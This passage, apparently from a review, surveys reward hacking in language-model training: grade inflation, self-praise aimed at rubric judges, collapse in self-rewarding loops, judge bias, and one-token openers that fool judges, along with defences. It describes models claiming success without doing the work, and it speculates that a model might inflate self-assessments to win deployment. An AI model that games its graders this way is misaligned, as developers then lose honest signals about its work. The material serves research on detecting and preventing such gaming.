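Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity explains the difference between tasks. When it is unclear what counts as a good answer, honest work earns a model less reward on average, so the guaranteed reward from a perfect grade offers a larger gain early in training.

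The lemma supports part of this explanation, since the advantage of manipulation is 0.8 when honest work receives a reward of 0.2, but only 0.2 when that reward is 0.8. However, this advantage depends on how low the honest reward is, so a clear but difficult task would have the same effect. Inflation is also more limited on easy tasks, because grades cannot exceed 1. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself a 1 has an inflation of only 0.20, so the lower figure for reviews is compatible with equally extreme self-grading. A better test of the ambiguity hypothesis would compare a clear task with an ambiguous one on which the model starts with the same accuracy.

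In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral inflated its grades but still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly. Africa and Ting suggest that sufficiently capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earned nothing extra in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do some arithmetic, and 500 rounds of training on its own grades did not destroy that ability.

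The experiment covers only two small models and the simplest form of manipulation. Africa and Ting also warn that removing the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understands how developers use its self-assessments might inflate them to make developers more likely to trust or deploy it, a possibility the Honest condition does not test.

### Answers that praise themselves

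Few developers would use a model's raw self-grade as the reward. More commonly, a separate judge scores the model's text against a rubric, a list of criteria. The model cannot set the score directly, but it can include a favourable evaluation of its own work in the text. If the judge mistakes that evaluation for evidence, the model is again partly grading itself.

Qwen-AgentWorld is a pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that simulate computer environments. Given a command or a click, they predict what a terminal, website or phone would show next. During training, a judge scored these predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the simulation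 more accurate. The judge could not simply reject claims of success, because real programs print similar messages.

The developers took three measures to keep praise from raising the grade. First, for some of the training data, a program checks the prediction and returns 0 or 1, which praise cannot influence. Second, the judge's instructions separate predictable content from content that can vary, such as timestamps, and require an exact match for the predictable parts, so inserting praise there earns no credit. Third, a strict extraction step passes on only the text between the tags that mark the prediction, so the judge does not receive the model's preceding reasoning or any praise in it.

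Extraction alone would not have stopped the phrases the developers found, because those phrases were inside the prediction. The program's check may not have been enough either. Zuo and colleagues combined the judge's score, which ranges from 5 to 25, with the program's score, which is 0 or 25, in a ratio of 9 to 1. If these are weights on two scores for the same prediction, the program can change the reward by at most 2.5 points. Praise that gained 3 points from the judge would add 2.7, so it would raise the reward even if it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The exact-match rule is probably the most important of the three measures, but it works only where there is a single correct text.

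### How much can self-praise distort a score?

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues measured the effect on science questions. They first trained a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. They then trained the small model using reinforcement learning with a separate judge. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the small model's answers for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

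One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The model described a derivation instead of giving one, wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the answer full marks. Another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for claims alone. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the judge could discount many of these claims but did so only when instructed to. This does not show that the stricter instructions would have worked during training. In the REALab experiments, a detector caught all of a standard agent's tampering, but not all of the tampering by another agent that had trained against the detector.

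The model may have learned the habit from the larger model's answers before reinforcement learning amplified it. In a second procedure, the small model wrote its own answers, and the larger one supplied only probabilities for each next token. After reinforcement learning from this starting point, 1.7% of answers contained flagged phrases, and regrading lowered the average only from 0.894 to 0.889. Rewording the larger model's instructions worked less well. Without the instruction to maximise the score, the first procedure led to outlines of answers that still received credit for content they did not contain.

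In these cases, nobody knows exactly how strongly the judge favoured self-praise. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore set the bias themselves, adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer praised itself. They tracked the score without the bonus separately. Training with this reward lowered a model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training the same model without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

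The problem can take a long time to appear. In a task about following instructions, the model began to exploit the bonus for self-praise only around step 478, compared with step 116 for a similar bonus for certain words. Early in training, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so learning to do the task well initially discouraged self-praise, and a short trial run would not have revealed the problem.

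Other developers have added checks for the same behaviour. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes a "hack-check" layer that looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier project in which models wrote long self-evaluations to fool the judge, and the researchers added rubric criteria to counter this.

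### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

All these measures try to keep the model's assessment of its own answer from affecting the score. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead asked for that assessment and rewarded the model for getting it right. They wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs and find its own mistakes. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so a grader has to read the argument. When they asked their proof writer to evaluate its own work, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

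The researchers trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier lists any problems and gives a score, and its reward is 1 minus the distance from the mathematicians' score. It could therefore get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a "meta-verifier", also on expert judgments, to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the figure partly reflects how well the verifier learned to produce analyses that the meta-verifier scores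 highly.

The proof writer then had to submit a proof along with an analysis and a self-grade. If its output had the right format, the reward was

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the self-grade, and *m* is the score for the quality of the self-analysis. The table shows the reward when the analysis gets full marks (*m* = 1).

| Verifier's score | Self-grade | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Total |
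|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect self-grade for a worthless proof earns nothing here, whereas it would earn the maximum in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition. Grading the proof as worthless earns 0.24, but a correct proof earns at least 0.76, so the reward still favors writing correct proofs. The prompt reinforced these incentives with a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

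The formula does not reward the model for expressing uncertainty. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that the verifier will give its proof a 1 and a 40% chance of a 0. With *m* fixed at 1, a self-grade of 1 earns an average of 0.144 for the self-assessment, while a self-grade of 0.5 earns 0.12. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving itself a 1, even when it estimates that the proof is only slightly more likely to pass than to fail.

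The reward also measures the accuracy of a self-assessment by its agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses an error and gives the proof a 1, a model that detects the error and gives itself a 0 loses 0.24 in reward. Training therefore favours self-assessments that miss the same errors as the verifier. The proof writer and verifier were also closely related, since each proof writer started from the current verifier's parameters, and later verifiers started from a model that could both write and verify proofs.

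In the last two rounds of training, the developers stopped using human labels for new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the reported problems. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough analyses with that score, and a 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

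On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model made 32 independent attempts at each and revised each attempt until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit. The proofs with the best self-grades scored significantly higher than the average attempt. But the final verifier awarded those scores, so the result could partly reflect errors that the verifier shared with the proof writer.

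Results graded by mathematicians are better evidence. For the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and checked the proofs, and kept revising them until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates where the top human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. These results show that a model can learn to judge its own proofs well. Shao and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained only on the verifier's score for the proof, so we don't know how much the 0.24 weight on self-assessment contributed.

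## Self-rewarding language models, where one set of weights answers and judges

DeepSeekMath-V2 rewarded a model's self-grades only for agreeing with a separate verifier. A self-rewarding language model trains without such a verifier. The model writes several answers to a question, then scores each one separately, and learns to imitate answers selected by those scores. Because the same parameters produce both the answers and the scores, every update to how the model answers also changes how it scores.

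The method blocks the simplest kind of inflation, in which the judge gives every answer a perfect grade, because training uses only the difference between the grades of two answers to the same question. If every answer gets 5 out of 5, there is no difference to train on. An answer gains undeserved credit only if the judge prefers it to another for the wrong reason.

### The loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of judging. The model's own earlier version had written these judgments, and the researchers kept the ones that ranked answers in the same order as human raters. Each round of self-rewarding then went as follows:

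1. The model writes four answers to a new question.
2. The same model scores each answer three times on a scale up to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The three scores are then averaged.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair. If all four averages are equal, the question is dropped.
4. Training on the pairs makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The new model is both writer and judge in the next round.

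The original experiment had two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

### Direct preference optimisation

Step 4 uses a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers had previously trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a frozen reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best policy for that problem:

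π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer, *r* its reward and β the strength of the penalty. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π\*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does. *Z*(*x*) is the same for all answers to a question, so it cancels when two of them are compared. For a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, the difference in implied reward is

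*m* = β [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*))].

Training minimises −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) is the implied probability that *y*⁺ is the better answer. This needs no separate reward model.

At the start of a round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so *m* is 0 and σ(*m*) is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the better answer 150 times as likely as before and the worse one 150 times less likely. A factor of 150 is modest for a long answer, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Then *m* is about 1 and σ(*m*) is 0.73. The strength of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(*m*), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27.

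The loss depends on which of the two answers scored higher, but not on the scores themselves. A pair scored 4.3 and 4.0 initially has the same weight as a pair scored 5 and 0, and a pair in the wrong order has the same weight as a correct one. The frozen reference model slows the policy's movement, but it doesn't score answers, so it can't correct a wrong label.

### The original results

Yuan and colleagues tested their model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before self-rewarding, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The last score was higher than those of several commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 at 17.2%.

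The model's judgments improved too. On pairs of answers that people had ranked, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. But most of its improvement as a judge came earlier, from human data. The examples of judging, which the researchers had checked against human rankings, had already raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%.

The average answer on AlpacaEval also grew, from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Language-model judges tend to prefer long answers, and both the training judge and GPT-4 were language models, so some of the higher win rate may come from length. The researchers also preferred the later models in their own blind comparison on 50 instructions. But on tests with fixed answers, results were flat or slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics problems and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions. *Process-based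 Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that self-rewarding had done poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

### An exploited judge and a changing judge

There are two possible explanations for the growth in length. The judge may have scored long answers higher from the start, so that training on its scores made the answers longer. This would also happen with a judge whose parameters never changed. Alternatively, training the model to write long answers may have strengthened the judge's bias toward them, because both depend on the same parameters. The next round would then reward length even more. The win rates and answer lengths are consistent with both explanations.

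An experimenter can test whether the trouble comes from a fixed flaw in the judge or from changes in the judge by using a saved copy of the initial model as the judge in every round, while the writer continues to learn. The trouble should continue if it comes from a fixed flaw and mostly stop if it comes from changes in the judge.

### What happens when the judge is frozen

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran this test. They first needed a measure of how well a model judges its own answers. Their "self-reward fidelity" is the average of

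1 − |*o*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*)|

over answers that the current model writes, where *r* is the model's own score and *o* is the score from an oracle, both between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is simply the share of answers on which the two agree. The oracle was GPT-5, a stronger language model, so "correct" here means that GPT-5 approves.

Fidelity depends on the answers as well as on the judge. If a model approves all of its answers without checking them, its fidelity is 90% when 90% of the answers are good and 40% when only 40% are.

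The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer sensitive questions safely. The model's initial fidelity was 84.8%, and the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. Zhu and colleagues then lowered the fidelity of the first round's labels by reversing some of the correct ones. Reversing 5% of the correct labels left quality almost unchanged after three rounds, while reversing 15% lowered it by 13.3 points. Training therefore switched from improving quality to reducing it at an initial fidelity between about 81% and 72%.

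In the frozen-judge comparison, both versions made the same first update on the same reversed labels. After that, one version used its current model as the judge and the other used the initial model. Neither received any more reversed labels. The table gives the percentage-point changes in the share of good answers.

| Correct labels reversed | Initial fidelity | First update, shared | Next two rounds, self-judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
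|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, the bad labels did almost no direct harm, since performance fell only half a point after the first update. Nearly all the damage came later, and only when the judge could change. A model that had learned from some wrong labels then produced more of them. The exact figures are uncertain, because at 67.8% fidelity the self-judge version lost only 9.2 points in the last two rounds, less than at 72.1%. But the version with a frozen judge lost just 0.4 points at 67.8%, so the contrast between the two holds.

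The initial judge disagreed with the oracle on about 15% of answers, so it had flaws to exploit, but the writer hardly exploited them in three rounds of training. Three rounds is short, and longer training can produce answers that the judge overrates, even if the judge is frozen or a separate model.

The range in which improvement turns to decline also depends on the model. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8%, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds even with no labels reversed. Its fidelity ended at 44.4%, almost the same as its share of good answers, as one would expect if it now approved nearly everything it wrote. In two stress tests that changed only the training questions, the share of good answers fell further, to 39.9% and 32.1%. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same tests on the 8B model with the judge frozen, the share still dropped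 in the first round but then stopped declining.

### Why one update changes both roles

Because answering and judging share parameters, a gradient descent step that trains answering can also change how accurately the model judges. Let *g*_A be the gradient of the loss for answering and *g*_J the gradient of the loss for judging accurately. A small step of size η against *g*_A changes the judging loss by about −η(*g*_A · *g*_J).

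For example, suppose a model has two parameters and *g*_J = (1, 2). If *g*_A is (2, 1), the dot product is 4, so a step of 0.1 lowers the judging loss by about 0.4. The model becomes a better judge by learning to answer, which may be what happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. If wrong labels change *g*_A to (2, −3), the dot product is −4 and the same step raises the judging loss by about 0.4.

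Zhu and colleagues prove versions of both statements. The proofs cover one small step on a fixed batch of answers, so they don't predict when repeated rounds will end in collapse. Wrong labels reverse the product only if they distort the answering gradient enough, which fits the finding that a few reversed labels did little harm.

### Removing the part of an update that alters the judge

Zhu and colleagues' defence keeps one set of parameters but limits how much training on answers can change the judge. They use 16 fixed question-answer pairs as probes. For each probe, they compute the difference between the log-probabilities of the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe". The gradient of this difference is the direction in parameter space that changes the verdict fastest.

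The defence then removes half of each training update's component along these directions:

new update = Δ − α*QQ*ᵀΔ,

where Δ is the original update, *QQ*ᵀ extracts the part that lies within the space of the 16 gradients, and α is 0.5. If the update is (3, 4) and a single probe has the gradient (1, 0), the defence shortens the update to (1.5, 4). The change in that verdict falls from 3 to 1.5, while the rest of the update stays the same. The method recomputes the directions at the start of each round. It doesn't need to know which verdicts are right, and it added 2.4% to the training time.

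The table shows the share of good answers from Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds, with ordinary training questions and in one of the stress tests. The share started at 89.9%.

| Version | Ordinary training | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Half of the component removed | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| All of the component removed | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

The defence recovered most of the loss in the stress test and did little harm in ordinary training. A little under half of the gain came from making smaller updates. When the researchers shortened the updates by the same amount as the defence did, without changing their direction, quality in the stress test was 79.4%. Removing random directions gave a similar result, 79.9%.

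The defence doesn't distinguish helpful changes in the judge from harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues checked the removed components against correct labels that the defence never used. In the stress test, 76% of what it removed was harmful and 15% helpful, measured by squared size. In ordinary training, 40% was harmful and 45% helpful. Blocking changes to the judge therefore helps when the judge's labels are unreliable and does some harm when they are good.

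The frozen judge does not always do better than the defence, either. In the same stress test, Qwen-2.5-7B ended at 81.7% with the defence and 79.4% with the frozen judge. For the small Llama model, the defence raised the final quality in ordinary training from 45.4% to 84.4%, but this was still below the 88.6% it had before any self-rewarding, so the best choice would have been not to train that model this way.

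The 16 probes also mainly protect judgment on the kind of question they contain. Safety probes raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in the stress test by 10.7 points on safety questions but by only about 3 points on science and general-knowledge questions.

### Other ways to separate part of the loop

Other researchers have separated different parts of the loop but kept the current model as the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives the judge its own training. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the current model's rankings with those of its previous version. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the better and worse answers from different versions of the model. The results in the table come from different tests, so only results in the same row are comparable.

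| Method | What it separates | Model | Plain self-rewarding | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | Training for judging from training for answering | Llama-3-8B | 35.5% of comparisons won | 39.4% |
| CREAM | The judge from its previous version | Llama 2, 7B | 40.1% average accuracy | 50.5% |
| CREAM | The same | Llama 3, 8B | 80.7% average accuracy | 83.4% |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | The sources of the better and worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% of comparisons won | 29.4% |

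#### A meta-judge

In Meta-Rewarding, the model writes seven answers to each question and judges each one eleven times. It then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares pairs of its judgments of the same answer. The best and worst judgments form a training pair, as do the best and worst answers.

The meta-judge soon developed its own bias toward high scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of four rounds, and report that the meta-judge's growing preference for whichever judgment came first prevented further progress. Lenat had a similar problem with Eurisko, because any safeguard the system could change needed another to check it.

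Still, the final model won more comparisons than the model trained with plain self-rewarding. Higher scores do no harm if the answers are still ranked correctly, although answers that all score close to 5 are harder to rank. The evidence that the judge improved is modest. On pairs of answers from the original model, guessing would agree with GPT-4 50% of the time. The final judge agreed 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the judge without this training and 56.0% for the original model.

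The same project also used a rule outside the model to counter the judge's preference for length. If the scores for a question range from 1 to 5, the rule used in the last round treats all answers with at least 3.4 points as equally good and picks the shortest as the better answer. It picks the longest answer with at most 2.6 points as the worse one. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. Training can't weaken this rule, because no parameter of the model affects it, but the rule corrects only a flaw the researchers already knew about.

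#### Agreement between successive versions

CREAM uses the reward that direct preference optimisation implies. The current model ranks five answers by how much more likely training has made them, and the previous version does the same. The share of pairs that both put in the same order is the consistency *C*. The loss then becomes

*C* × loss for the pair + (1 − *C*) × loss for the reversed pair.

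If *C* is 1, this is ordinary training. If *C* is 0.73, the first update is 46% as strong, and training pushes the implied probability σ(*m*) towards 0.73 instead of 1. If *C* is below 0.5, training favours the answer that the current model ranked lower. This can matter in practice because, with plain self-rewarding, the first two versions of Llama 3 agreed on only 39% of pairs.

CREAM averages *C* over all questions, so it makes training more cautious overall but doesn't identify which pairs are doubtful. Two successive versions can also make the same mistake. By the last round, CREAM's versions agreed on 92% of pairs, yet Wang, He and colleagues report that ranking accuracy on test pairs never exceeded about 70%. Many of the rankings the versions agreed on were therefore probably wrong.

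For Llama 2, CREAM's main benefit was preventing a decline. Plain self-rewarding lowered the model's average from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it slightly, to 50.5%. An external reward model, with help from the correct answers, raised it to 59.4%. With the stronger Llama 3, CREAM did slightly better than the external model (83.4% against 82.1%). In Zhu and colleagues' stress tests, CREAM preserved more of the models' answer quality than plain self-rewarding in all eight comparisons, but quality still declined.

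#### Answers from the past and the future

Temporal Self-Rewarding addresses a different weakness. The update in direct preference optimisation is proportional to

(1 − σ(*m*)) [∇log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − ∇log π(*y*⁻|*x*)].

As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the two gradients in the brackets become more alike. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from plain self-rewarding, the gap between better and worse answers shrank to a ninth over four rounds. A smaller gap weakens the training signal and makes small errors by the judge more likely to reverse the ranking of a pair.

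The remedy is to take the worse answer in a pair from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes new candidates for the better answer. The method then restores the current model's earlier parameters and trains it on the improved pairs. Each round takes about twice as much work, so the comparison ran the method for two rounds and plain self-rewarding for four.

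Most of the gain came from the old answers. Without the future model, the method won 29.1% of comparisons after four rounds, against 29.4% for the full version. This makes sense for credit assignment, because an answer from a much weaker model is usually worse, and even a mediocre judge can detect the difference. But the current model is still the only judge. When the researchers replaced it with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both the temporal method and plain self-rewarding did better. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the temporal method's advantage shrank to less than one point, 33.7% against 32.9%.

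### The case for letting a model judge itself

Self-rewarding can work even when answers barely get longer. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, the plain version with the length rule raised its length-corrected win rate from 25.5% to 35.5%, while its answers grew only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters. An outside reward model can do worse than the model's own judgments. After one round, a 34-billion-parameter reward model gave a win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judgment. The researchers suspect that the outside model preferred long answers.

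A judge that learns can also keep up with the writer. In Zhu and colleagues' ordinary training on safety questions, three of the four models improved, and Llama-3.1-8B ended 0.7 points higher with its changing judge than with a frozen one. In the stress test, however, it ended 13.2 points lower. (Some later methods take a middle course, with a teacher that follows the model slowly.)

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a model that rewards each answer with the log-probability it already gives that answer, instead of writing a verdict. More likely answers therefore get higher rewards. By the formula for the best policy, if *r* = log π, the reference model is the current one and β is 1, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones.

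Suppose a model gives Sydney a 60% chance of being the capital of Australia and Canberra 40%. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give Sydney 69% after one round, and a second round raises that to 84%. If the model had started with 60% for Canberra, the same process would have made it right more often.

The main theorem concerns the share of questions on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

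1/(γδ√*n*) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀/(1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)].

There are *T* rounds with *n* pairs each. The quantity κ₀ is the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the initial model's probability for its top answer, so κ₀ is large when that model is unsure. The constant *c* is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up.

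Only the second term in the brackets depends on κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues think this is why repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. With *n* = 10,000, *c* = 0.01 and κ₀ = 64, the sum in the brackets falls from 10 + 8 = 18 after one round to 10 + 0.7 = 10.7 after three.

More rounds can at most halve the bound, even though the second term shrinks exponentially. Since *c* covers the initial model too, κ₀ can't be greater than 1/*c*, so the second term is never larger than the first. If the initial model is unsure, *c* is small and the first term stays large however long training continues.

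The assumptions are also demanding. The best policy must be one that the model can represent, and *c* and γ must stay above zero throughout training, which rules out some kinds of breakdown. For long answers, *c* is tiny, because a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.003% even when each token has a probability of 90%.

The theorem concerns only the model's confidence, so a model that is 99% sure Australia's capital is Sydney satisfies it as well as one that is 99% sure it is Canberra. The guarantee implies better answers only if the answer the model rates most likely is usually right. Zhu and colleagues found the same condition in their experiments when they lowered the fidelity of the labels.

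A developer can check that condition with a small number of outside labels. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, 32 labelled answers gave an average estimated fidelity of 90.5% for a healthy model and 73.3% for one that had declined, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points. With 256 labels, the deviations fell to 1.1 and 1.7.

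## Separate judges and judge panels, and the wrong answers they all accept

A self-rewarding model changes its own judge as it learns. Using a different model as the judge prevents this. But the judge still has little evidence beyond the answer itself, and it may have learned from much the same text as the model it scores. Either problem may lead it to accept wrong answers, and training can then make such answers more common.

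### Do judges favour their own kind?

One common argument for a separate judge is that language models tend to prefer their own answers. Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from quality. It had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others, and looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. The largest Qwen2.5 model was rarely wrong on the mathematics problems, so when it chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it in 86% of cases.

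The 86% may not reflect favouritism either. A model that fails to solve a problem may also struggle to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. On a set of factual questions, the same large Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons involving many judges, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after subtracting this control.

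Judges also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four model families, with no judge scoring its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

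Hiding the authors' names does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer and found no self-preference when names were hidden, but labelling a choice as the judge's own raised that choice's score. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task.

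A judge's self-preference matters less when training a model than when ranking different models. GRPO and direct preference optimisation compare several answers from the same model, so a fixed bonus for that model's style cancels out. If the judge accepts some wrong answers more readily than others, that bias remains.

### Openers that pass as answers

Some judges accept text that contains no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only an opener such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and the judge kept marking these correct, even though its prompt included the correct answer and it only had to compare the response with that answer.

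The researchers then tried ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and GPT-o1 6.0%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%, so larger judges were not always safer.

Zhao and colleagues repaired this flaw fairly easily. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time, although none of them had been in the added data, and it agreed with human graders about as well as before.

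Some newer or specialised judges have little trouble with these strings. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 kinds and found that xVerify, a small model trained to compare answers with a reference, accepted none of them on more than 0.4% of problems. They also showed that a judge's flaw matters only if the model in training stumbles on it. The expected number of rewards per training step is

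number of responses × share that contain the string × share of those that the judge accepts.

With 256 responses per step, a string that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while a string that always passes but appears in only 0.5% earns about 1.3. A string took over in 12 of their main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so had the highest expected number of rewards. In only six of those runs was it also the string that the judge accepted most often.

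Lyu and colleagues had to plant the strings in the model's earlier training data, because the original model wrote them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Wrong answers that look like real solutions don't have to be planted, because a model that fails half of its problems already writes them often.

### A check that the judge never sees

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied wrong answers that judges accept, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main experiment put Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, through two rounds of self-rewarding with 128 questions each. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones.

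A hidden check compared every final answer with the correct number. Neither the model nor the judge received the result, so training could not affect the check. The judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy is the average credit inflation per answer.

If *a* is the accuracy, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that the judge rejects), the judge passes

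*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

of all answers. Subtracting *a* gives

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *f* was 0.651 and *m* was about 0.036. The gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the judge's pass rate of 0.716 minus *a*. Since *f* is at most 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, the share of wrong answers.

Training widened the gap close to this limit. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In a control that rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, the gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the judge's reward, rather than the training method, must have caused the inflation.

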